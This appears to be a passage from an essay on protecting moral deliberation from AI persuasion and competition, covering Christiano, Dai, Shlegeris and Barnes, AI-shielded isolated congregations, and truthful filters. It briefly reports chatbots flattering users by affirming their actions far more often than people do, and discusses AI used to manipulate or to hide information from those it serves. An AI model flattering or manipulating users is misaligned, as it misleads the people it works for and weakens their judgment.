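Christiano wondered whether people would stop deliberating about morality together during the dangerous period, or whether they would keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them from the results. He also wondered whether communities could trust one another again afterwards, though this worried him less.

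He had reason to worry, since people who enjoy arguing about politics are unlikely to stop for a decade just because it would be prudent. Some moral questions also can't wait. Ruth's village has to vote on the field this year, and parents have to teach their children something in the meantime. In more recent comments, Dai argues that many chances to improve the long-run future come during the transition to advanced AI, including its early stages. If he is right, others may answer some moral questions before the people who postponed them return to them.

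Whether outsiders would trust it matters more for a sanctuary. One reader pointed out to Christiano that if persuasion became powerful enough, small groups whose members trusted one another could still think together but might be unable to share what they learned with anyone else. Such a group could reach a true and important conclusion after twenty years, and every outside filter would treat its messengers as a possible attack.

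### Handing the competition to machines

Christiano explains his wider aim in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. He uses "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. If Alice and Bob have to compete for many years before they get time to think, the competition will change them, and they may end up with values that helped them win instead of values they would have chosen.

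Groups that want time to think could agree to stop competing in the meantime, but they would also have to stop most economic development, since growth can give one side an advantage. Christiano proposes instead that each group have an aligned AI compete on its behalf. The AI would make money, keep the group safe and hold on to whatever it gains until the group decides what to do with it. A sanctuary with such an AI would depend much less on a host society, because the AI would earn the residents' income and defend them.

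Talking is the difficult case, because Alice and Bob need to learn from each other and every conversation also gives them a chance to manipulate each other. They could separate and think alone, possibly for a very long time, but when they met again, either might have become hostile and be hiding it. Christiano suggests some exotic remedies, such as showing each other records of what happened while they were apart, and expects all this to be messy.

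The groups' relative power will also change while they talk. If they deliberate at a comfortable human pace while their AIs compete at full speed, one group may win before they agree on anything, and the winner has less reason to be generous. Christiano suggests that they might agree early on not to find out who is ahead until they reach a settlement. An isolated village would find this easier than most people, since it already hears little news.

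It is unclear how long people would have. In the comments on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano wrote that he had imagined ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but that this might not be realistic. His best guess, which he didn't think very likely, was that some people would take years or decades to make their decisions, under agreements that kept them from falling too far behind those who moved faster.

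### Whether people think well when nothing forces them to

A community that keeps making mistakes about how the world works tends to lose money and members to competing communities. If an AI kept the community rich and safe whatever its members believed, they could go on being wrong indefinitely. Christiano found this frightening, and wrote that the only remedy might be "waiting for someone to snap out of it".

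Dai was more pessimistic. He suggested that competition may be the only reason people learned to reason as well as they do. He traced today's standards for evidence and argument to the European Enlightenment and said they spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or match Europe's wealth. He thinks that without that pressure the standards could drift like fashions in clothes, since people choose beliefs partly to impress one another. This resembles Hanson's idea of cultural drift, applied to ways of thinking.

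He also asked what would happen to public argument if machines took over the competition for jobs, allies and partners. People often speak and write to show that they are clever or loyal, which helps them compete for these things. If machines competed instead, people might lose some of their motive for thinking in public, along with their motive for cheating.

Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss, which would save about 5% of the future's value. By his figures, a group that gave up competition for a quiet place to think would sacrifice only a modest amount, but by Dai's figures the loss could be far too large to justify.

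Neither Dai nor Christiano had much evidence. Dai described friends who had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, including one he had trusted with a lot of his money. Christiano saw little sign that such decline is usually permanent, and noted that violence and insecure property seem essential to many accounts of societies declining. Aligned AI would presumably protect people from both.

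Christiano hoped that some safe kinds of competition could continue, such as states trying to be the best place to live. The rivalry between the Cistercians and Cluny is a small example, since Cluny tightened some of its customs after the stricter Cistercians criticized it, without anyone going hungry as a result.

Christiano worried most about people locking in a view too early. Someone who fears manipulation might ask an AI to hold him permanently to his current beliefs, when neither he nor the AI can distinguish manipulation from learning. Christiano favoured restricting some binding commitments of this kind, though he admitted that this would be paternalistic. He thought totalitarian governments were only a small part of the risk of early lock-in, since people could also lock in their own views.

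### A congregation that lasts a thousand years

In a 2025 essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a possible future in which Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 still teach that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old, behind AI shields that keep out any evidence to the contrary.

To get there, he assumes away problems that might otherwise decide the future first. He assumes that AI does not take over, that no person or government uses it to dominate everyone else, and that taxes on AI companies pay for an income people can live on without working. He also assumes that governments neither make every AI expose its users to other points of view nor let people seal themselves off completely, so something like current American norms on home schooling continues.

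Isolation becomes more attractive in this world because the outside gets more dangerous, and parents who keep their children away from it would be right about the danger. AI can try out new ideas and entertainments much faster than human writers can, and keep whatever holds people's attention. Today clever people study the very rich to find ways of getting money out of them, but hardly anyone does this to a schoolteacher. Once AI does this work for almost nothing, everyone becomes a target. Shlegeris imagines that any stranger who flirts with you might be following a plan that an AI spent the equivalent of years preparing.

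Isolation also becomes easier. At present, religious parents have to check books and films, find alternative lessons and live near families who think as they do. They often settle for something worse than the secular version, because a small community has few good novelists. An AI could write them ten thousand novels as gripping as secular bestsellers, teach their children university-level calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message for signs of doubt. The largest drawback of isolation today is probably economic, because children from closed communities may lack the qualifications and contacts that good jobs require. This drawback mostly disappears if nobody needs a job.

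Some of this could happen without very advanced AI. A congregation of 300 families could never have afforded a large staff of censors, but a commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* imagined that one censor with AI assistants might soon do work that used to take hundreds or thousands of people.

Longer lives could remove another source of change, the new ideas that young people usually bring in as older leaders die. If medicine kept everyone alive, the elders who made the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025. Shlegeris adds that societies might restrict voting to people who were alive at the singularity, including these elders, because otherwise power would go to whoever had the most descendants.

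Even so, if nobody died and no children were born, a congregation that wanted to keep half its members from 2025 to 3000 could lose only about one in 1,400 a year. Amish retention of 85%, spread over 60 years of adult life, means that roughly one member in 370 leaves each year, and at that rate only about 7% of the congregation would remain in 3000. Real departures happen mostly in youth, so people who had stayed until 50 might be far more loyal than this suggests, and new children could replace those who left. But the shield would still have to be much better than anything the Amish have.

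### Whether people would choose the shield

Shlegeris bases his argument on the view that most people who had to choose between a belief central to their identity and a principle such as "believe what you'd believe if you were smarter and more informed" would keep the belief. He thinks a devout Christian would switch to another AI if a very capable one told her that her faith was unfounded. Many of his friends expect closed communities to open up once their members have thought things through, but he suspects these friends assume that everyone values truth as much as they do.

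The experience of the Haredim and the Amish only partly supports this. Most Haredim in Israel go online, although many of their rabbis would prefer that they didn't, so many of them don't treat every outside influence as a threat to their identity. But they remain Haredi, and most Amish teenagers with smartphones still join the church. Many people seem to want both their faith and the outside world, and would probably buy an assistant that offered both while filtering out what was most likely to make them doubt their faith.

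Assistants of roughly this kind may already exist. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, Tappin describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did and left users more convinced that they were right. However, the disputes were personal, and agreeing with someone about a quarrel is very different from hiding geology from them.

In experiments, conversations with a language model weakened belief in conspiracy theories, which is evidence against Shlegeris's view. People can evidently give up beliefs they care about once they are in the conversation. Shlegeris could reply that the volunteers had agreed to have that conversation, while the homeschoolers he describes would refuse it. A better test would be to offer religious people two free assistants for a year, tell them honestly that users of one tend to lose their faith, and see which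 they choose.

A believer who values truth over comfort could still refuse that assistant, because she knows that a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk her out of a true belief as well as a false one, and she may be unable to tell which is happening. Christiano advised people in almost the same position not to treat untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. The main difference is that he meant the refusal to be temporary, while Shlegeris's congregation never gets round to ending it.

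Several commenters doubted that anyone would get to make such a choice. One argued that leading AI companies' published rules already require objectivity, so an aligned AI would refuse to act as an absolute shield. Another thought OpenAI's rules would let Christian parents use its AI to teach their children that the Earth is young. Under those rules, instructions from whoever sets up an assistant can take priority over the user's, so a church could run an assistant that kept certain information from its members.

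The most detailed objection came from a commenter who thought no company would sell a chatbot that prevented its users from ever talking to an honest one. Most people would meet an honest chatbot sooner or later, out of curiosity or by accident. If it cared about them and thought they were in a bad situation, it could persuade them to keep talking until they had worked through their doubts. The commenter wasn't very confident and thought much would depend on the law.

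Shlegeris replied that the honest chatbot and a swindler's chatbot would look much alike from inside the congregation, since both would be unfamiliar and would try to keep a private conversation going. Parents would have good reason to let their own AI watch such conversations and step in. He added that companies can compete to tell customers what they want to hear, and that making every AI follow one approved way of reflecting would be illiberal. When he asked whether it was surprising that America allows home schooling, his critic said no, but still doubted that isolation would become common enough to divide society.

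The critic is probably right that some members would leave. Malki did, with little more than a chatbot. But a better guard would have detected her first question about large families and told her parents that evening. In replying to the critic, Shlegeris also says little about who controls the guard. An adult who asks her own AI to screen out swindlers can change her mind next year, but a ten-year-old girl's guard follows her father's instructions, and if she and her father live for centuries, she may still need his permission at 300.

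### Filters that come too late

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a similar outcome, based on how ideologies spread. Those that tell their followers to recruit others and keep their children in the faith already tend to grow. Their growth is limited because children only partly absorb what their parents believe, chance plays a large role, and the facts sometimes discredit false ideas. Persuasive AI could pass an ideology to the next generation much more exactly and make its truth matter less to its success. The ideologies that spread most aggressively would then grow even faster.

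In her most pessimistic scenario, people become so easy to manipulate that a short video is enough, and they need protective filters to stay sane. Groups with different ideologies then cut themselves off from one another almost completely. This happens because many families each take a reasonable precaution, without any founder deciding to set up a sanctuary, and eventually people have nobody left to argue with.

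Barnes thinks timing matters a good deal. If most people adopt truthful assistants and filters before persuasion becomes powerful, those filters can protect them. If powerful persuasion comes first, whoever controls it can shape what everyone accepts as a truthful filter. In her more hopeful scenario, independent groups certify AIs as truthful, and most people install software that hides anything not written by a certified AI or a certified person. Most people accept the certified AIs because these AIs often report what different groups believe instead of answering directly.

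One of her smaller proposals is a tool that wouldn't have to judge content. It could rewrite a text or edit a video to make the same points with less charm or less attractive actors. This suits moral reflection because unfamiliar arguments would still reach the reader. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion came mainly from the number of factual claims, so a dull version that kept every claim might persuade almost as well. The tool might have to limit how many claims the reader sees each day.

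Truthful filters are much harder to build for moral questions. A developer can easily train an AI to persuade by asking people whether it persuaded them, but training one to explain correctly requires someone who knows the right answer. In a comment on Barnes's essay, Dai pointed out that this gap is probably widest in philosophy, where people have little idea what would make an explanation correct. A filter could check a claim about vaccines against medical evidence, but it has no similar way to check whether eating animals is wrong.

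### Waiting for better philosophy

Defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, Dai wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, and he thinks this could take several decades at least, judging by how slowly related fields have moved. He doubts that it can happen in time without a long pause in AI development. In a 2026 interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical questions or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. (An AI voice reads out his side of the interview, and the interviewer's, to protect his privacy.)

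If institutions can be enough, a group might not need a guard that recognises bad philosophy and could settle for rules that are easier to check, such as hearing both sides of a question and waiting a month before deciding. These rules would make manipulation harder, although a patient manipulator could follow them all and still succeed.

AI might also help with the philosophy, but Dai is wary of this. He describes a philosophical problem as an exponentially growing tree of arguments, objections and replies, and nobody knows how much of it people must explore to reach the right answer. AI could extend the tree far faster than people can read it. Many people would be tempted to let AI draw the conclusion, while those who insisted on judging for themselves could still get it wrong. He also warns that different people may get different answers from their AIs. A congregation and its neighbours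 could each consult an AI that sounds wise and end up disagreeing more than before.

The philosopher Will MacAskill is more hopeful about what companies can do now. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that the character of AI models is among the most neglected influences on how the future goes. He would give models a general concern for other people and train them to help users reflect on their own values, without promoting a particular moral view. Dai objects to such plans on the grounds that people disagree strongly about which arguments are good, and that most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. This is a harsh view of most people, and the objection would apply equally to a sanctuary run entirely by humans.

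Rahman and colleagues' experiment gives a more specific reason for caution. Their chatbots had instructions much like the ones MacAskill recommends, yet people who talked to them still gave more weight to their own interests for a while. An AI guard that discussed its decisions with the people it protected could have the same effect on them every day, even if it blocked every message from outside.
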